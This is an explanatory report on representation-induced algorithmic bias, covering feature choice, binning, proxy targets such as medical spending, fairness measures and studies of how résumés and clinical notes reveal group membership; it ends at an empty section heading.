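# Algorithmic bias arising from how data and features are represented

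## What a data representation is and what counts as bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a computer system treats people. Accounts of its causes usually start with who is in the data and who is missing. Another cause is how the data describe each person. Lending software evaluates a loan applicant using only a record of her features, which are the items of information a model takes as input, expressed as numbers. That record is her representation. Two banks with identical customers and the same kind of model can turn away different people because they keep different records.

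Representation-induced bias is an unfair difference in outcomes that changes when the representation changes and everything else, including the people, the learning method and the approval rule, stays the same. This condition matters because many disparities have other causes and would remain after any change to the record. Elstner and Potthast (2026) observe in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* that fairness research has many methods for judging decisions made from a representation but generally takes the representation itself as given.

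### From applicant to record

A 24-year-old woman who rents her flat wants a loan to buy a van for her cleaning business. The bank wants to know whether she is a good risk. No database has a column for that, so an analyst picks a recorded outcome to stand in for it (a proxy target), such as three missed payments within two years. Another analyst might pick the profit on the loan and would get a different ranking of applicants.

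The next step is choosing the features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists the columns of a widely used public dataset of German bank loans. They include the amount and duration of the loan, credit history, savings, type of housing, years at the current address, and whether the applicant has a registered telephone line. There is no column for years of rent paid on time, so this step leaves out that evidence even if it is the best in an applicant's favour. Some of the included columns may also correlate with an applicant's sex or ethnicity, which would make them proxy features.

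Then someone groups the values. Ceccon and colleagues split age at 25 to compare younger with older borrowers. Replacing exact values with a few ranges is called binning, and if a bank binned its model's age input this way, the model couldn't tell the van buyer's age from a 19-year-old's. Her housing status, "rents", needs an encoding, a rule that turns the category into model input. "Rents" could become the number 1 in a single column, or a yes in one of three yes-or-no columns. If the form asks for the loan's purpose in a text box, the bank may run her sentence about the van through a language model and keep only the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding.

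### Merging, separating and changing form

We can write all of this as a function $\varphi$ that maps a person $p$ to a record $\varphi(p)$. The model is a function $f$ from records to scores, so the score for $p$ is $f(\varphi(p))$. The model cannot use any information that $\varphi$ drops. Three kinds of failure are possible.

A representation merges two people $p$ and $q$ when $\varphi(p) = \varphi(q)$ even though they differ in a way that matters for the decision. Every model $f$ then gives them the same output, $f(\varphi(p)) = f(\varphi(q))$. The most accurate score a model can give a record $r$ is the average outcome of everyone who shares it, $E[Y \mid \varphi = r]$, where $Y$ is 1 for a person who would repay and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 applicants share the record "no credit history". Twenty of them have paid rent on time for a decade, and 19 of those would repay. Of the other 80,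 41 would repay. All 100 get a score of 0.60. If the bank's cutoff is 0.70, it refuses all of them, including the twenty who paid rent on time, 95% of whom would have repaid. Adding a column for rent history would raise the score of those twenty to 0.95 and lower the score of the other 80 to 0.51. If the twenty are mostly recent immigrants, merging them with the other applicants also creates a disparity between groups.

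Data representations are most likely to leave out rare characteristics. Elstner and Potthast simulated 400 people, each with a list of the features relevant to their own case, and built a common record from every feature that at least 2% of the population had reported. The record kept 93.5% of the features reported by members of the largest subgroup (60% of the population) and 70.8% of those reported by members of the smallest (5%). They had designed the subgroups to have distinctive features, so the direction of the gap was expected, but the simulation shows how a seemingly harmless minimum-frequency rule can produce such a gap.

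Separating is the reverse failure. Two people $p$ and $q$ are alike in everything that matters, but $\varphi(p) \neq \varphi(q)$, and the difference between their records reflects something that should not count, such as ethnicity. Separating takes effect less automatically than merging because it only allows a model to treat the two people differently. Whether the model does so depends on the outcomes in its training data.

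Unlike the other changes, changing form neither adds nor removes information. If $h$ is a one-to-one recoding, anyone can recover the old record $\varphi(p)$ from the new record $h(\varphi(p))$. A perfect learner with unlimited data would make the same decisions from either record, but actual learners do not. If housing is coded as 1 for renting, 2 for owning and 3 for living rent-free, a linear model multiplies the code by one weight $w$, so it adds $w$, $2w$ or $3w$ to a person's score. The amount added for owners is therefore exactly midway between the other two, regardless of the data. With three yes-or-no columns, each category gets its own weight.

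### The construct space and the observed space

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) defines "what matters" by distinguishing two spaces. The construct space contains people as they really are with respect to the task, with a distance $d_P$ that correctly measures how alike any two of them are. A construct is a quality the decision ought to depend on, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The observed space contains the records, with its own distance $\hat d$, and an observation process $g$ maps the construct space to the observed space. In the paper's running example, a college wants to admit applicants with grit but has to rely on a survey score. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples that fit lending. The debt-to-credit ratio stands in for frugality, and loan default stands in for creditworthiness,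 so the target is a measurement just as the features are.

Friedler and colleagues list several ways for $g$ to go wrong. An observed feature can be a noisy version of a construct, an unknown mixture of several, or something unrelated to any of them, and some constructs may leave no trace in the record at all. They measure the overall damage as distortion, the smallest number $\rho$ for which

$$|d_P(p,q) - \hat d(g(p), g(q))| \le \rho$$

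holds for every pair of people. Merging is a large distance that shrinks to zero, and separating is a small distance that grows. Changes of form register as well, since recoding moves records around: with the single housing code, renters are twice as far from rent-free lodgers as from owners, and with three columns all the pairs are equally far apart. A measure of lost information would miss this. Friedler and colleagues consider such a measure in a footnote and set it aside, on the ground that a decision-maker has no need to reconstruct the constructs from the record, but does need similar people to have similar records.

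They call bias structural when the distortion between groups is large relative to the distortion within groups. Their example is research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admission test, work differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on what the scores measure for that group.

All this assumes that a correct distance between people exists, though nobody can observe it. Certifying a system as fair therefore requires a further assumption, and Friedler and colleagues identify two that most of the literature makes without stating them. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that distortion is tiny, so the records can be trusted. A rule that gives similar records similar results then also gives similar people similar results, although a yes-or-no decision can still separate two almost identical applicants who fall on either side of the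 cutoff. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, or should be treated as if they did. Under this assumption, a rule that equalises results across groups is non-discriminatory.

The two assumptions call for incompatible rules. If the gap between groups in the records comes from bad measurement, trusting the records carries the gap into the decisions. If the gap is real, equalising results treats some individuals worse than less qualified members of another group. Data from the observed space alone cannot show which assumption holds, but it may help to measure the same construct in a second way and compare the results, where this is possible. Research on individual test questions does roughly this.

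### Two measures of unfairness

To say that a change of representation made outcomes less fair, one needs a number. Two measures are in wide use, and both compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability on which the law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the lender approves the loan and $Y = 1$ that the applicant would repay it. Demographic parity holds when groups A and B have the same approval rate:

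$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid B).$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A, Y = 1) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid B, Y = 1).$$

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay a loan. The lender approves 60 people in group A, including 45 repayers, and 40 in group B, including 30 repayers. The approval rates are 60% and 40%, a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. Among repayers, the approval rates are 90% (45 of 50) and 60% (30 of 50), an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points. Yet the groups look equal in the lender's own records, because 75% of approved borrowers repay in both (45 of 60 and 30 of 40).

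If the lender now approves another 20 people in group B, all of whom will default, the demographic parity gap falls to zero but the equal opportunity gap stays at 30. Following earlier work, Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also point out that when repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, whereas equal opportunity always permits one.

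But equal opportunity depends on $Y$, so using it requires trusting the recorded outcome. This is a weakness in lending, because the 20 group B applicants who would have repaid but were refused loans don't appear in the lender's data as repayers. Demographic parity needs only the decisions and the group labels, which is one reason people still use it.

Neither measure takes the features into account. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and they prove that two situations can have the same joint statistics of decision, group and outcome even when their causal structures differ and call for different judgements about fairness. A 30-point gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bad representation. The evidence comes from changing the representation from $\varphi$ to $\varphi'$, while keeping the people, the learning method and the approval rule the same, and measuring the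 difference $\Delta(\varphi) - \Delta(\varphi')$, where $\Delta(\varphi)$ is the gap under $\varphi$.

### Two subjects with similar names

The established term "representation bias" means having too few examples of a group, which is a different problem from the one this report covers. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines it as training data that under-represent parts of the target population, so that the model generalises poorly to them. A survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high-school students has this problem because it misses dropouts and the home-schooled. Even a random medical sample may have it if pregnant people make up only 5%. The natural remedy is to collect more data from the under-represented group, but this doesn't fix merging. With ten times as many applicants in the rent example, the bank would have a more precise estimate of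 the same 0.60.

"Representational harm" concerns how a system portrays groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) contrasts it with allocational harm, the unfair denial of opportunities or resources in areas such as employment, finance and housing. An image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women can affect what people believe about women, even though it does not deny anyone a loan. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) classify the system behaviours that cause these harms as stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and identify the harm itself as the entrenchment of social hierarchies.

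The border with representational harm is not perfectly clean. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, model stereotyping as a distortion on the way from construct space to observed space. They pick one member $c$ of a group as its exemplar and shift every other member $p$ to

$$p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)p + \alpha c.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the distances between members of the group are halved, and at $\alpha = 1$ the whole group collapses into a single point, the most extreme form of merging. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this can happen when feature selection leaves out the features that tell members of the group apart. They also derive how the shift changes the coefficients of a linear regression, so a stereotyped record can lead to unequal decisions as well as being objectionable in itself.

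### Missing people against wrong labels

In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, presented at the Italian AI conference Ital-IA 2025, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared the effects of underrepresentation and flaws in the recorded data by deliberately introducing one problem at a time into five tabular and two medical-imaging datasets. To create underrepresentation, they deleted a share of the disadvantaged group from the training data, up to all of it. To create label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the true one, they changed a share of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable. To measure how well the other features acted as proxies for the protected attribute, they trained a second model to predict the attribute from those features and recorded its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other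 (0.5 is guessing).

Ceccon and colleagues left the test data undamaged. They say in the full version that "unbiased" here means only a random sample of the original dataset, including any flaws it already had. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and attribute | Undamaged | Whole group deleted | One fifth of labels flipped | All labels flipped | AUC for guessing the attribute |
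|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local violent crime), race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
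| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

In the first row, deleting 80% of the women from the training data changed the gap by one point, while deleting all of them widened it from 8 points to 21. Flipping the label of one in five high-earning women had the same effect as deleting every woman, even though all the women stayed in the sample. Across the table, deletion produced a statistically significant increase in the gap only for sex in Adult and in the chest X-rays, and the gap shrank for marital status.

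Sampling still matters, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result to neglect inclusion. A model can do without data from a group when the features predict the outcome in much the same way for that group as for everyone else, and this may be roughly true of these datasets. The German results are also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 13 points around a baseline gap of 7.

The last column helps to explain why the same flipped labels widened the gap between groups much more in some datasets than in others. When the features predict group membership well, the model can learn the false pattern for the mislabeled group alone, so that group's true positive rate falls while the other's holds steady. In Compas and Folktables, where the features reveal less about group membership, the flipped labels lower both groups' rates. The gap stays small even though both groups are worse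 off. Ceccon and colleagues tested this explanation by removing features from Adult, starting with the most revealing. As the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap. The change was smaller in Folktables, where the AUC started at 0.68.

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of damage. In six of the eight comparisons with one fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. They take this as a warning that hastily adding people with badly made labels can hurt the group it was supposed to help. The warning is plausible but weakly supported, because the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of the six comparisons, marital status in Adult.

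## Choosing what the system predicts

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. In working systems, labels are usually flawed because of an ordinary design decision to predict a proxy, such as medical spending or errors on a claim form. That decision can bias a model even if every feature is correct.

### How an accurate model can still be biased

Let $Y$ be the construct, say the cost of the care a patient needs, and let $\tilde Y$ be the recorded outcome, say what insurers actually paid. The record is the construct plus an error:

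$$\tilde Y = Y + \varepsilon, \qquad E[\varepsilon \mid G = g] = b_g,$$

where $G$ is the patient's group. (*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses the same form for biased admissions scores.) If $b_g$ is the same for every group, the error shifts everyone equally and does little harm to comparisons between groups. Label bias arises when $b_g$ differs.

Now suppose the model is as good as anyone could ask on the record. At every score $r$, and in every group, the average recorded outcome is exactly $r$. Subtracting the error gives the average of the construct:

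$$E[Y \mid R = r, G = g] = r - E[\varepsilon \mid R = r, G = g].$$

Suppose a model scores patients by predicted spending, and at every score, spending equals need in group A but is \$2,000 less than need in group B. Patients with a score of \$10,000 then need \$10,000 of care in group A and \$12,000 in group B, so a single cutoff requires group B patients to be sicker to qualify. More data won't help, because the model already predicts spending correctly.

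Predicting spending more accurately can even worsen the bias. Suppose two patients each need \$10,000 of care, but spending is \$10,000 for the one from group A and \$8,000 for the one from group B. If the groups are the same size and the features carry no information about group membership, the model predicts \$9,000 for both patients and ranks them equally. If the features reveal the group, the model can predict \$10,000 and \$8,000, which is more accurate but ranks the group B patient below an equally needy patient from group A.

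Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, start with the best possible predictor of the recorded outcome, one that uses both the features and the group. They define the target as biased if people from different groups with the same score from that predictor differ, on average, in the construct the outcome is meant to measure. When the target is biased, the common repair of fitting a separate model to each group to make all the forecasts accurate can therefore introduce unfairness.

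### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its inputs, scores and training target, along with the patients' later health records. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for an algorithm in use.

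Working out who would gain most from such a programme is a hard causal problem. Health systems simplified it by assuming that the neediest patients would benefit most, and the developer simplified it further by using spending as a proxy for need. The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race) and predicted total medical spending in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

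Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. The algorithm looked fair when judged on spending, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the median score, later costs were \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were \$35,541 and \$34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

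The bias arises because spending is an imperfect measure of illness, and its error differs by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated \$1,801 less spending per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, mistrust and barriers that insurance doesn't remove, such as transport, childcare and time off work. The gap would have been easy to miss in the raw totals, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average (\$8,442 against \$7,540 for White patients).

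To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's most quoted result. The swaps relied on health outcomes that nobody knew when the algorithm produced its scores, so the result doesn't forecast what a better algorithm would do.

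In a second, more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. None used race as an input. The table covers the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data held back from training. It shows their share of all patients' spending and illness, and how many of them were Black.

| Target | Share of total spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
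|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the models differ by less than five percentage points on the three performance measures. A developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. The people, the learning method and the selection rule stayed the same, so the difference in the Black share is representation-induced bias in the strict sense.

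Human review did not close the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

### Newer systems

Evidence on later systems is less direct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) discusses an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department's algorithm instead predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. This target grouped people who lied with people who made mistakes on the form. If claimants with complicated circumstances make more honest mistakes, the gap between inaccuracy and fraud is larger for them.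 Coston cites 2024 reporting that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, including by age and disability. The choice of target is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require the kind of retraining that Obermeyer and colleagues did.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) question the other assumption in the care-management case, that the people at highest risk are the ones an intervention will help. Public agencies mostly judge their systems on predictive accuracy, but an accurate system may not improve outcomes. The paper gives the example of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success. The alternative is to predict how much each person would benefit, but this has practical problems too. In one large pilot,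 caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes based on their estimated benefit to the jobseeker.

### Judging a target as a measurement

Psychologists and education researchers have long measured things they can't observe, and they have terms for the ways these measurements can fail. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply those terms to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. They start from the premise that any such measurement rests on assumptions, which a developer should write down and test.

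Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, which is whether a measurement stays the same when the construct being measured hasn't changed. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the following year. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But a measurement can be repeatable and still wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach also set out seven aspects of validity.

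| Aspect | Question for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Spending passes, since sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content validity | Which meaning of the construct do we intend, and does the target capture all of it and nothing else? | Spending reflects access to care as well as health |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Two reoffending scores based on arrests will agree, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest |
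| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up a different construct? | Only 18% of patients selected for care management were Black, despite worse average health |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in building it? | At equal predicted spending, Black patients were sicker |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we already believe about the construct? | Income used as a measure of social status mostly reproduces the link between status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes |
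| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Using spending widens existing health disparities |

Of these checks, predictive validity would most directly have exposed the care-management problem. The usual practice of testing a model on held-out data would only have compared predicted spending with actual spending. Checking predictive validity requires an outcome from outside the model, and the health records already contained several.

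Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree, with no threshold for passing. Coston proposes a pass-or-fail test for one kind, discriminant validity. The developer names some acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome separately, then checks whether the model's errors are reliably larger for the outcome it should not predict than for the acceptable ones. Coston applied this test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, and Coston treats the race result as inconclusive rather than as proof of a fault.

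That model raises some concern because its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with race and only 0.22 with the grades it was trained to predict. The test itself seems less informative here, because a model that had learned nothing about race would probably also fail it. In this dataset 93% of people are white, so giving everyone a 93% chance of being white produces an average squared error of about 0.065, while giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades produces 0.25.

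### Changing the target

The most direct remedy is a better target. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, demonstrate this for diabetes with a US health survey of about 18,000 adults. The survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes, and included a blood test for everyone. A model that predicted the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race underestimated the true risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. As the algebra above suggests, including race as a feature did not prevent the underestimation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues corrected it by changing the target to a positive blood test or a diagnosis.

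Few organisations can afford to test everyone, but a sample may be enough. A hospital could give the blood test to a random selection of patients and check whether a given score corresponds to the same rate of disease in each group. The selection has to be random because if doctors test only the patients they already suspect of having diabetes, the new data will have the same gaps as the old. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure called AEquity that can compare candidate targets using a small sample. In a test on health-cost data, a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the total, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table of retrained models.

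A third option is to combine targets. After their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing future spending with an index of predicted spending and predicted health, and leaving the rest of the system alone, cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is a large reduction for such a small change, but the count of chronic conditions measures health, as does part of the new target.

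The weights in such an index are a further choice. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, define the combined score as

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat y^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,$$

where $\hat y^{(k)}$ is the prediction for target $k$, put on a common scale. Using a synthetic version of the care-management data, they searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The answer was 0.05 on total spending, zero on avoidable spending and 0.95 on chronic conditions, which is hardly a combination at all. It also doesn't show that these weights measure need best, since the search maximised the Black share and not accuracy about need. The more useful finding may be how much depended on the weights. Nearly 5% of patients moved into or out of the selected group as the weights changed. When the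 programme had room for 10% of patients, however, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting, so their places did not depend on which target the developer preferred.

### When every target is biased

Ceccon and colleagues, citing Jacobs and Wallach, call measurement bias inevitable, and the diabetes result supports this objection. The number of chronic conditions was the best of the three targets in the care-management study, but a condition is generally counted only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, that target also understates their need, and the true gap is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

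Checks on a target can also be circular. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, tests whether scores rise with need. In one trial, which used a blood-sugar marker to measure need, the correlation was high, at 0.826. But the marker was also one of the model's inputs, so part of the correlation arose because the scores were calculated from the marker.

Despite this objection, some targets are better than others. A very noisy target can still be useful for comparing groups if its average error is the same in each group. Mhasawade and colleagues consider a second measure that depends on true need and, among people with the same need, is unrelated to group. They show that if people with equal scores differ by group on this measure, they must also differ by group in true need. Finding no difference on the measure is weaker evidence that need is equal, because noise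 may hide a real difference.

The case that a measure meets this condition has to rest on knowledge of how the measurement is made, because no dataset can establish it alone. The case is strong for a blood test given to a random sample but weak for arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. There is also no equivalent of the blood test to compare arrests with. If a model keeps failing validity checks, Coston advises returning to the problem formulation and considering whether the task is suitable for prediction at all.

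## Features that reveal group membership

Even with a sound target, a model can treat groups unequally because of the features it receives, without anyone intending it or knowing about it. The most common precaution is to delete the protected attribute, such as ethnicity from a lender's model or sex from a hiring model. This often fails because other features carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and gives the example of redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because their residents are poor or people of colour.

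### A model that knows only the district

Suppose a lender's applicants come in equal numbers from groups A and B and live in two districts. 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 2. In the past, loan officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B in each district. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict the past decision, $\tilde Y$, from the district alone.

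Without the group, the best prediction for a record $x$ is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely each group is given that record:

$$E[\tilde Y \mid X = x] = \sum_g \Pr(G = g \mid X = x)\, E[\tilde Y \mid X = x, G = g].$$

Four in five applicants from district 1 belong to group B, so the model predicts an approval rate of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44% there. In district 2 it predicts 56%. The average prediction is 53.6% for group A and 46.4% for group B, so the gap falls from 20 points to 7.2. The two districts' predictions are only 12 points apart because each district is mixed, and the groups' averages are closer still because each group lives in both districts.

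But a lender has to turn predictions into decisions. If it approves only applicants who score above 50%, it rejects everyone in district 1, which means 80% of group B and 20% of group A. That 60-point gap is three times the gap in the past decisions. It would be just as large if the loan officers had approved 51% of group A and 49% of group B, because the model would predict 49.4% and 50.6% for districts 1 and 2 respectively, and the same cutoff would reject the same people. A cutoff at 40% would approve everyone and leave no gap.

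### Weak clues in combination

Even if the lender also deletes the district, most records contain many weaker clues. Suppose 60% of group B and 40% of group A would answer yes to each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers are independent within each group. One answer identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time. Using the majority of five answers raises this to 68%, 25 answers to 85%, and 101 answers to 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as they are combined, but together they can reveal a person's group even if none looks suspicious alone.

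Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that details in résumés without names can add up to reveal a candidate's sex. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. They then asked language models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex, and scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure that equals 1 when every guess is right. With only the languages added, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 for sex, about the same as with no added details. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, then adding volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. The researchers chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries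 for women, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

Even if an employer deletes the languages from résumés, other details may still reveal applicants' ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* by giving all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language line and varying only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine language models still identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, but with the subtlest clues the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

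Software can also add clues that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered word endings. A simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 0.900 for résumés written by ChatGPT and 0.915 for those written by Gemini. The main clue was the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist), which the models used more often for women. ChatGPT used *Fachmann* more often for men, and the word remained a clue even after the researchers converted it to a form covering both sexes. Whether the name was German or Turkish left almost no trace, so redundant encoding, though common, does not always occur.

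Amazon encountered the problem in an experimental hiring tool that it began building in 2014 and trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Citing five people familiar with the project, Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. The tool also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and it often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

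Removing a sensitive attribute and the features most correlated with it only partly hides group membership. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports that classifiers could still predict sensitive characteristics after both were removed. One reason is that a correlation coefficient measures only straight-line relationships, while a flexible model can also use curved ones and combinations of features.

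### Race in nurses' notes

The most detailed study of this kind of leak, *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022), used nursing notes on 28,032 patients of a Boston hospital and 29,807 patients of a New York one, who had all described themselves as Black or White. The researchers trained a model to predict race from the notes, read through its most useful words, and deleted every explicit racial term, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that pointed to race. They then trained new models on the remaining text.

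The best model for predicting patients' race from their clinical notes reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC was at least 0.7 in every subgroup, including patients with diabetes, patients with high blood pressure and patients in different hospital units. Removing common words about skin from the Boston notes lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered it to 0.73.

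Some of the remaining clues were obvious, such as "kosher" and "Russian" for White patients in New York and "Baptist" for Black patients. Others reflected real differences in health, such as the higher rates of sickle cell disease and asthma among Black patients. Still others may reflect differences in care. Words for redness, paleness and bruising strongly predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that staff may be missing the signs on darker skin, but their data cannot confirm it. Notes on Black patients in New York were also more likely to contain "very demanding" (0.24% of patients against 0.07%), which is a judgement about the person rather than a clinical finding.

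Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that human reviewers could not tell whether a model was relying on race. But the experiment doesn't show that the model identifies race from notes better than physicians do, because the model would also have done no better than chance on these ten notes. It had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about the other two.

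To test whether the hidden information could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, and had an imaginary hospital treat eligible White patients more often. They then trained a model on the hospital's decisions, using the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition as inputs. When the hospital's gap in treatment was 10 points, the model recommended treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often than to White patients. When the hospital's gap was 30 points, the gap in recommendations was nearly 10 points. As with average scores in the district example, deleting race reduced the bias but did not remove it. The simulation shows that notes can transmit a bias, but because the hospital's bias was invented, it does not show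 that any hospital's model has done so.

### Knowing the group and using it

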